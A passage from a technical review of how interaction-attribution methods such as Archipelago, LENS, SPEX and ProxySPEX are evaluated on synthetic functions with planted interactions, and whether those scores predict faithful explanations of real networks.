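| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.58 | 0.52 | n/a | n/a |

The best settings were different here. Using zeros as replacements, which had failed on brackets and palindromes, gave some of the highest scores, while Group Ablation with jointly drawn replacements fell from 0.94 on brackets to chance level.

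Jumelet and Zuidema offer two explanations: success on formal languages may not predict success on English, or RoBERTa may use the dependency tree less than they expected. Their experiment can't show which is right, because nobody knows which interactions RoBERTa uses. Agreement with the tree correlated only weakly (0.14) with the model's acceptability judgments.

Even the scores around 0.75 are hard to interpret. A word's parent is often right next to it. In their example, "I mixed the sugar into the butter", three of the six words that have a parent are next to it. A method that gave high scores to neighboring words would therefore beat 0.5 without detecting any grammar. Later tests on language models also use interactions that people labeled instead of planted ones. These include the tests in *SPEX* (2025) on long texts and in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026)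 on Google's Gemma 3 models.

### An exclusive or made of pixels

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) planted a rule in images of 64 by 64 pixels. Every image in their exclusive-or task contains a T shape and an L shape, each of which either brightens or darkens the background. The image belongs to the first class if both shapes have the same effect, and to the second class otherwise. All four combinations are equally common, so neither shape predicts the class by itself.

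As in the earlier example with two marks, a model without the interaction can be right at most 75% of the time. Clark and colleagues' neural networks were right at least 99.9% of the time, whether the background was random noise, smoothed noise or photographs, so the networks must have combined the shapes.

But the benchmark scores only single pixels, by checking whether those with the highest importance scores lie inside the two shapes. In another of its tasks, each image contains either the T or the L, and a linear model can tell the classes apart. The answer key contains both shapes in this task and in the exclusive-or task, so the same importance map would get a perfect score whether the model is additive or computes an exclusive or.

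Across all the tasks, Clark and colleagues found that popular explanation methods often did no better than random scores or edge detectors that ignore the model. This result is a serious problem for importance maps, but it doesn't show how well interaction methods would perform.

The images could be used to test interaction methods if each shape were treated as one feature. The natural replacement for a shape would be the same shape with its brightness reversed. If the output is 0 for the first class and 1 for the second, the four-corner difference is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Erasing a shape would be a poor choice because every training image contains both shapes, so training doesn't determine what the network does when one is missing.

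Scoring pairs of pixels would be much harder. Each shape covers 256 pixels before blurring, which gives 65,536 pairs between the shapes. A network needs only a few of them. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a model may use only some of the pixels in the key and be equally correct.

Smoothed backgrounds add another difficulty. Suppose p and q are pixels in the two shapes, and b and c are nearby background pixels that help the network remove noise. A network that computes (p − b)(q − c) has four interactions:

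pq − pc − bq + bc

A key based on the shapes contains only the first. Clark and colleagues deliberately count background pixels as unimportant because these pixels have no statistical association with the class, so their key describes the data rather than the network.

### Rules planted in real text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted rules in movie reviews and Wikipedia comments. They invented new tokens, inserted them into copies of real texts, and set the labels according to the tokens. In one rule, an indicator token determines the label only if a context token is also present. In another, the order of two tokens determines the label.

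The models learned the planted rules, scoring at least 99.7% on test texts that all contained the planted tokens. Models trained on the original texts scored 50% on these texts, so nothing else in them predicted the labels. Adding the rules reduced accuracy on ordinary texts by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average.

These checks prove that the models use the planted tokens, but not that they combine them. If the context token is always present in the test, a model can ignore it and still get every label right. For the order rule, a model can subtract one token's position from the other's, an additive calculation, and use the sign of the result. Bastings and colleagues discouraged such solutions by inserting single planted tokens into some ordinary training texts without changing the labels. A test on texts with only one of the tokens would show whether this worked.

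Bastings and colleagues tested methods that score one token at a time. For BERT, a pretrained language model, the length of the gradient vector identified 87% to 100% of the tokens in the two-token rules. For an LSTM, it identified 50% to 56%, about what a method would get if it always found one token and missed the other. They left interaction methods for future work.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained rules into a language model with two billion parameters. They made 720 versions, each answering a yes-or-no question such as whether to buy a car. The input has ten fields, and the answer follows a hidden decision tree that tests one to four of them. They kept only models that were more than 95% accurate on validation data.

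A tree can test two fields without making them interact. If each field splits the cases evenly and independently, the tree has four equally common outcomes, and a balanced rule assigns "yes" to two of them. Of the six possible balanced rules, four depend on only one field, and the other two are exclusive or and its opposite. Zhong and colleagues write that every rule depends on all the fields in its tree, but the sampling procedure they describe doesn't clearly rule out the first four. Anyone who uses these models to test interaction methods should first check that each tree's output depends on all its fields.

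*Pando* scores how well an AI agent identifies the relevant fields, but not how well it identifies which fields interact. The agent sees ten example decisions, with or without the output of an explanation method. For two-field trees, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 76% with the examples alone and 90% when relevance patching, a gradient-based method, was added. For four-field trees, the scores were 34% and 57%. Most methods that don't use gradients helped little or not at all.

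The way researchers plant a rule can also affect the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the *Pando* models on the same rules with a different training method. The original models had lost some of their general conversational ability, and retraining restored much of it. Where this ability improved most, the logit lens, which translates a model's internal activations into words, also tended to get better at recovering the rule. A poor result on one set of models may therefore occur because training damaged them.

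### Interactions planted in a language model's answers

In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) planted interactions in answers that language models had already given. They wanted to know whether models treat people with two identities differently from what each identity alone would predict. Several models answered 82 questionnaire items about 10,000 fictional people in India, who varied in six attributes, including gender, religion and caste. The researchers tested 738 pairs of attribute values.

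Real answers have no answer key, so they built one with a "plasmode" design, which keeps the structure of real data and adds a known effect:

1. Calculate the average answer and how much each attribute value shifts it.
2. Rebuild each person's answers from the average, that person's six shifts and whatever is left over, with the sign of the leftover part flipped at random. This preserves the main effects and the amount of noise but cancels the interactions.
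3. Shift the answers for everyone in a few chosen pairs by a known amount, or plant nothing.

Many audits report an interaction between two values if the pair is farther from a reference than either value alone. Rahul and colleagues use an example to show why this fails. Suppose being a woman adds 3 points of anxiety and being Muslim adds 4 points of depression. If the effects add up, a Muslim woman is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference, which is farther than either value alone, so the audit reports an interaction that doesn't exist.

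Their own method, Addis, measures the distance from the additive prediction instead. It compares this distance with distances in data that keep the main effects but have no interactions. The results were:

| Method | Datasets with a false pair when nothing is planted | False pairs per dataset | Power | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule, compared with shuffled identities | 100% | 66.1 | 48% | 0.94 |
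| Usual rule, compared with additive data | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32% | 0.01 |
| Addis | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84% | 0.01 |

Shuffling identities removes the main effects along with the interactions, so almost any real effect looks unusual by comparison. A better comparison prevents false pairs, but the usual rule still misses most of the planted interactions.

The 84% is probably too favorable to Addis, as Rahul and colleagues acknowledge, because the planted pairs were ones that Addis had already found in real answers. With five randomly chosen pairs and answers rounded to whole numbers, power was only 30% for interactions of the same size. Doubling the size raised power to 78%, but 28% of the reported pairs were then false. Addis also found only 53% of interactions that affected a single questionnaire item. A regression on each item found 97%, but nearly half of the pairs it reported were false.

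Rounding also makes the answer key uncertain. Suppose a person's underlying score is 2.2, two attributes each add 0.2, and scores above 2.5 round up to 3. Either attribute alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. The four-corner difference is 3 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 1, although the underlying effects are additive.

Rounding created at least a tiny interaction in almost every pair. If every reported pair counts as false, Addis made an error in 40% of datasets with no planted interactions. The rate falls to 20% if we excuse the three or so pairs per dataset where rounding creates a detectable interaction, and to 13% with a looser cutoff that excuses about 14. The published alternatives made errors in at least 73% of datasets when about three pairs are excused, compared with 20% for Addis.

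The main effects and noise in this benchmark are realistic, but no language model computed the planted interactions. The benchmark can therefore test statistical methods that work from a table of answers, but not methods that query a network or read its weights.

Rahul and colleagues also tested the models themselves. They wrote four versions of the same description that differed only in two identity labels, which is a four-corner calculation with real words as replacements. In all 13 open models, changing gender and sexual orientation together had a different effect from the sum of the effects of changing each alone. Nobody planted this interaction, but the models' answers do depend on the combination of labels.

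### Certainty and realism

The designs differ in how strong the evidence is that the model uses the planted interaction, and in how closely the task resembles real use:

| Design | Does the model use the interaction? | What the test scores | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity rule | Yes, accuracy proves it | Pairs | Tiny network, artificial strings |
| Brackets | Probably, but counting would also give perfect accuracy | Pairs | Tiny network, artificial strings |
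| *XAI-TRIS* exclusive or | Yes, but it may use only some of the pixels | Single pixels | Artificial shapes, some on real photographs |
| Two-token rules | It uses the tokens but may not combine them | Single tokens | Real texts and a pretrained model, invented tokens |
| *Pando* | Depends on the tree | Single fields | Pretrained language model, invented decisions |
| Plasmode | No model computes it | Pairs | Real main effects and noise |

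Bastings and colleagues' rule with an indicator and a context token would be the easiest to turn into a realistic test of interaction methods. Its training data already contain texts with both tokens, with either one alone, and with neither, so deleting a token leaves a text like those the model was trained on. Researchers would need to confirm that neither token alone affects the model's output, and then check whether each method ranks the planted pair first.

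## Does a good synthetic score predict a faithful explanation of a real network?

To test this directly, researchers would rank the same interaction methods twice, once by their scores on functions with known interactions and once by how faithfully they explain networks trained on real data. If the two rankings agreed, a synthetic score would be a useful guide to faithfulness on real networks. The comparison would need more than a handful of methods, because two unrelated rankings of three methods have a one-in-six chance of being identical.

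None of the papers that introduced NID, Archipelago, LENS and SPEX compares a method's synthetic score with the faithfulness of its explanations of a real network. The papers do check their methods on real data, but most of these checks don't measure faithfulness.

### Do the interactions improve predictions?

Tsang, Cheng and Liu added NID's top-ranked interactions to an additive model trained on real data. The added terms recovered 98% to 101% of the full network's accuracy gain over the additive model.

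A figure close to 100% is partly a product of the procedure, which keeps adding interactions until the validation error is as low as the full network's. A poor ranking could also reach that figure with a longer list, so the length of the list is a better measure of NID than the percentage. The extended model also learns its interaction terms from the data, not from the network, so a term that uses a near-copy of a feature can improve predictions even if the network ignores the copy.

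Gao and Sun ran a similar check on French motor insurance data. Adding the roughly 12 pairs that LENS selected to an additive model gave 90% of the improvement from adding all candidate pairs. On two credit datasets, adding the few pairs that LENS selected left accuracy about the same or slightly better. When interactions barely improve prediction, a good list of pairs scores about the same on this check as an empty list.

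### Do people agree with the explanation?

Tsang and colleagues compared Archipelago's output with human annotations. For sentences, they correlated each method's phrase scores with people's sentiment ratings of the same phrases. For images, they checked whether high scores fell on regions that people had labeled with the class the network predicted. The next table shows these results beside the ranking AUCs from their synthetic functions.

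| Method | Synthetic: products | Synthetic: AND terms | Real: phrases (correlation) | Real: image regions (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archipelago | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | n/a | n/a | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 1.0 | 0.50–0.53 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.0 | n/a | 0.13 | n/a |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.0 | 0.50–0.51 | −0.02 | 0.53 |

Archipelago comes first on both the synthetic functions and the real network, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two tests evaluate different parts of it. The synthetic test evaluates ArchDetect, which finds interactions, and the real one evaluates ArchAttribute, which scores each group of features. The other interaction methods score nearly the same on the synthetic functions, so those scores couldn't have predicted the methods' order on phrases.

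The phrase test also doesn't measure interactions as the synthetic answer keys define them. Suppose a sentiment model gives 0 to a blank text, −2 to "bad", −2 to "awful" and −3 to both words together. The four-corner difference is −3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 1, which is positive because the second word lowers the score by less than it would alone. ArchAttribute keeps both words, blanks out the rest and reports the whole change, −3. People also rate the phrase as negative, which matches ArchAttribute's score but not the correct interaction score. Integrated Gradients, which scores single features, beat every interaction index on both tasks, presumably for the same reason.

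Agreement with people can also penalize a faithful explanation, for instance when a network recognizes boats partly by the water around them.

Another experiment in the same paper depends only on the models' behavior. Tsang and colleagues supplemented ArchDetect's usual two contexts with random mixtures of input and baseline features, and checked how much its list of top pairs changed. For both a language model and an image classifier, the list became stable after one or two additions. This supports their assumption that mixed contexts matter little in real models. But they average over the contexts, so a third context has only a third of the weight, and we should expect some stability whatever the model does.

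### Does the interaction recur in a second model?

LENS keeps a pair only if a second model, trained on separate data, learns a similar interaction. On the insurance data, the strongest pair in the first model was vehicle age and vehicle brand, which LENS kept because the second model reproduced 78% of its pattern. LENS rejected the fifth-strongest pair, vehicle age and region, because the second model reproduced only 3% of its pattern.

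Rejecting the interaction is right for an insurer who wants to set prices, but wrong for someone auditing the first model. The interaction typically moves that model's predicted claim rate by about 6%, and the model will apply it to every customer it prices. Replication tests whether an interaction is stable across training samples, but a faithful explanation of one model has to include the unstable interactions too.

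Gao and Sun's results also show how real data can differ from their synthetic designs. The table gives the average number of pairs that LENS with boosted trees returns as its size floor rises.

| Size floor | Synthetic, three true pairs | French insurance | HELOC credit | UCI credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 3% | 3.0 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
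| 10% | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

On the synthetic data, the floor hardly matters in this range because the true pairs are far stronger than the false ones. The real datasets have no such gap, so the length of the list depends heavily on the floor. Another setting, the share of a pair's strength that the second model must reproduce, seemed harmless on the synthetic data because it had almost no effect on the results. But on the insurance data, raising it from a quarter to a half cut the list from 12 pairs to 6.4.

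### Can the explanation predict the model's output?

The closest substitute for measuring faithfulness is testing whether an explanation predicts how the model behaves when the input changes. *SPEX* uses this test for language models. It replaces random sets of words, or sentences in some tasks, with a mask token, records the model's output, and builds a simpler function that predicts the output from which words or sentences are masked. It then measures R², the share of the output's variance that the function explains, on 10,000 new masks for each text.

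The simpler function is a sum of terms, one for each important set of words. A term changes sign each time a word in its set is masked. The coefficient for a pair of words is a quarter of the four-corner difference, averaged over every way of keeping or masking the other words.

Unlike most prediction tests, this one puts a limit on how wrong the interactions can be. The terms are uncorrelated across random masks, so each error in a coefficient adds separately to the prediction error:

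1 − R² = (sum of squared errors in the coefficients) / (sum of squared true coefficients)

The denominator of R² excludes the constant term, which is the average output. If R² is 0.9, no missing interaction can account for more than 10% of the variance. A function that predicts nearly all the masked outputs can't have badly wrong coefficients.

However, the limit applies only to the masks in the test. Each random mask removes about half the words. For a 400-word review, almost every mask leaves between 170 and 230 words, so almost none of the tested texts resemble the original. An explanation can be accurate for these fragments but wrong about the full review. The choice of replacement also matters, as it did on the formal languages.

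On inputs of up to about 1,000 words or sentences, SPEX predicted a model's outputs on masked text up to 20% better than methods that score words one at a time. On short texts, it did about as well as the best interaction indices.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), the successor to SPEX, fits boosted trees to the masked outputs, reads the coefficients from the trees, and keeps the largest. It needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX for equally accurate predictions, and about 200 coefficients were enough. It predicted 15% to 25% better than a LASSO regression, which gives each word a single weight.

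The ranking of the methods changed with the number of queries. In another test, Butler and colleagues used each explanation to choose the words whose removal should change the output most. SPEX outperformed the LASSO on movie reviews, but on the other three datasets it had too few masks to do so. A ranking on real data therefore also depends on its settings, and a synthetic ranking can match it only if the two tests use similar numbers of queries.

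Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to 96 attention heads, which are components of a language model. They switched off random sets of heads, measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions, and used the explanation to predict which heads to keep. On new questions, the models pruned this way were more accurate than those pruned with the LASSO or by picking the best of 5,000 random sets. This is good evidence that the explanation captured how the heads work together, because they tested its predictions by running the pruned models.

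### Two synthetic functions and one real task

One experiment in *ProxySPEX* comes close to the missing comparison. Butler and colleagues tested four kinds of model as the proxy that learns from masked outputs: a LASSO, a random forest, a neural network and boosted trees. They used R² to score each one on two synthetic functions and on real movie reviews.

Both synthetic functions have a term for each of ten randomly chosen sets of five features, and the hierarchical function also has a term for every subset of those sets. Boosted trees were clearly the best proxy on the hierarchical function and on the movie reviews, but they did poorly on the function without the subset terms.

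This happens because a tree is grown by choosing each split to reduce the prediction error as much as possible. Suppose the output depends only on whether an odd or even number of five words is missing. Knowing which of any four words are missing doesn't help predict the output, so the first four splits don't reduce the error and there is no basis for choosing them. In the hierarchical function, the smaller terms allow each split along the way to reduce the error.

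Real language models seem to be closer to the hierarchical function. Butler and colleagues took the strongest interactions in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, and removed one feature at a time from each interaction. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the strongest interactions.

Results on the hierarchical function correctly predicted the best method on the real task, but results on the other synthetic function would have been misleading. Butler and colleagues designed the hierarchical function to resemble what they had seen in real models, so this wasn't a blind prediction. It still suggests that a synthetic test is more useful when its designer has first studied the kind of model it is meant to represent.

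### Do rankings of single-feature methods carry over?

The only larger comparison of synthetic and real rankings covers methods that score single features. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turn each explanation into one curve per feature, add the curves, and measure how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions on new data. They compared four methods on 13 real datasets and nine synthetic designs, using four kinds of model.

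Partial dependence plots (PDP) and SHAP ranked in the opposite order on real datasets from their order on synthetic designs with independent features. A PDP shows the model's average prediction as one feature varies, while SHAP divides each prediction among the features. PDP beat SHAP on all five of these synthetic designs, by 0.005 in R² on average. On the real datasets, SHAP beat PDP in 12 of 13 cases, by 0.096 on average.

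PDP was bound to win on the synthetic designs with independent features, because the sum of the PDP curves is provably the best additive approximation of the model when features are independent. This guarantee does not hold when features are correlated, and averaging over unrealistic inputs can then distort the PDP curves, as it can distort the results of LENS and H-squared.

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the ranking depends entirely on whether the features are dependent. Their evidence is good but indirect, because real datasets differ from the synthetic ones in many other ways. Comparing SHAP and PDP on their correlated synthetic designs would test this conclusion better, since only the correlation would change. PDP does show its weakness on those designs. With a correlation of 0.85 between features, its R² was 0.54 on a neural network, compared with 0.89 on boosted trees.

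Most of SHAP's lead over PDP on real data comes from scale, because PDP's curves mostly had the right shapes but the wrong sizes. When Selbæk and Hammer allowed each curve to be stretched or shrunk to fit the model, PDP's score rose from 0.70 to 0.81 and SHAP's from 0.80 to 0.82. This cut SHAP's lead from 0.096 to 0.018.

A method can't score higher on this measure by finding interactions, because the measure only adds up curves for single features. Selbæk and Hammer suggest adding surfaces for pairs, but a model with many features has so many pairs that someone would have to choose which to include. The result is therefore a reason for caution about synthetic rankings in general, but it doesn't show which interaction methods would change rank.

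Rankings of explanation methods can change even between two synthetic tests. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) tested nine single-feature methods on silhouettes of artificial birds, on time series that trace the birds' outlines, and on tabular data with three features. They built the answer key by removing a part, such as a wing, and recording how much the trained model's output changed. The table shows how closely five of the methods matched the key, where 1 is a perfect match.

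| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | n/a |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Gradient | 0.38 | n/a | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | n/a | 0.64 |

RISE and KernelSHAP tied on the silhouettes, but RISE did much better on the time series, although both tests use the same birds. Part of this gap comes from the settings, because KernelSHAP scored larger regions of each silhouette but up to 1,251 separate points in each time series.

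The measure matters too. LIME had the lowest similarity score on the silhouettes and the best score on the other two measures.

The gradient scores almost perfectly on the table because that test removes a feature by lowering it by one hundredth of its range. The change in output after such a small step is almost exactly the gradient times the size of the step, so the answer key and the method calculate nearly the same thing. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues regard synthetic tests as a complement to evaluations in real applications, and their results support that view.

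### Which measure of faithfulness?

The missing study would also need a measure for the real networks, and the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of methods. SHAP came first in Selbæk and Hammer's test on real data, but Butler and colleagues note that its R² on masked inputs falls below zero, meaning it predicts less accurately than always guessing the average output.

Shapley values can be correct by their own definition and still predict the output of random masks poorly, because they weren't designed for that. Suppose the output is 1 if three words are all present and 0 otherwise. Each word's Shapley value is 1/3, so adding the values of the words present predicts 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This prediction is right for the full text and the empty text but wrong for the six other masks, and its R² over all eight masks is −0.90. The best additive prediction gives each word a weight of 1/4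 and has an R² of 0.43.

Selbæk and Hammer also tested the measures by damaging explanations on purpose and checking whether each measure scored the intact version better. A measure called faithfulness correlation did so in 98% of comparisons, and their own did in 97%. A third, infidelity, did reasonably well when the damage was added noise. But when they shuffled each curve's values, so that the effects no longer belonged to the right feature values, infidelity scored the shuffled version better about two thirds of the time. Two measures that give better scores to explanations concentrated on a few features also scored the damaged versions better about two thirds of the time.

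These results matter for any comparison with synthetic scores. If the measure used on real networks scores damaged explanations above intact ones, a low correlation between the rankings would not be evidence for or against the synthetic tests.

### Does failure on a known function disqualify a method?

The main argument for synthetic tests is that if a method fails when the answer is known, we have no reason to trust it when the answer is unknown. H-squared is the best example. Main effects and weak spurious interactions ruined its ranking on networks fitted to formulas. Real networks have both, so we should expect the same failure there.

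Failing a synthetic test is weaker evidence against a method when the failure depends on something unusual about the test. In the synthetic half of the Archipelago comparison, the Shapley indices failed on terms that require 20 features to match. *SPEX* reports that the important interactions in its text tasks usually involve fewer than five features, so failing to find a 20-feature interaction is a poor reason to reject a method for text. Similarly, replacing symbols with zeros failed on artificial brackets but gave some of the highest scores on English sentences.

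A failure is therefore a good reason to reject a method only if whatever caused it is also present in the real model. The argument gives no reason to trust a method that passes. Archipelago, for instance, scored perfectly on its developers' test but did much worse on Gao and Sun's.

### Are the test functions too simple?

Critics can object that most synthetic tests use few features, make those features independent, and include only a small number of low-order interactions. The evidence supports the first two objections more than the third.

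The number of features makes a large difference. F1–F10 have at most ten active features, while the movie reviews in *ProxySPEX* have 256 to 512 words. A 400-word review contains 79,800 pairs and more than ten million sets of three. A program can calculate a Shapley interaction index exactly for eight features, but for 400 words it has to estimate the index from a sample, and *SPEX* notes that existing interaction indices become impractical beyond about 20 features. A perfect score on a small function shows that the definition works, but it is only weak evidence that the approximation would be accurate on a long text.

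Whether the features are independent also matters, as the reversal between PDP and SHAP shows. This is a fault of the usual designs rather than of synthetic data in general, because researchers can generate correlated features as easily as independent ones. Selbæk and Hammer's designs and Gao and Sun's noisy copies both revealed problems that independent features had hidden.

The complaint about sparse, low-order functions is less convincing for language models. If 200 coefficients can predict most of the variation in the output of a model with hundreds of input words, the model's behavior under masking is sparse. SPEX searches for sparse solutions, so it would tend to find them, but a function with many more important interactions would give a low R². *SPEX* acknowledges that the method can fail when the interactions aren't sparse. Still, 200 terms is far more than the four to seven in F2–F10.

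Models of tabular data may be different. On the credit datasets, LENS found no clear boundary between strong and weak interactions, whereas the synthetic design had three strong ones and almost nothing else.

Researchers could take more realistic test functions from real models. When SPEX or ProxySPEX accurately predicts a language model's outputs on masked inputs, the function it has learned is a formula with hundreds of features and known coefficients. Researchers could run other interaction methods on that formula and compare the results with its exact interactions. This test would favor methods that look for the same kind of structure, so it would be fairer to include functions learned by several methods.
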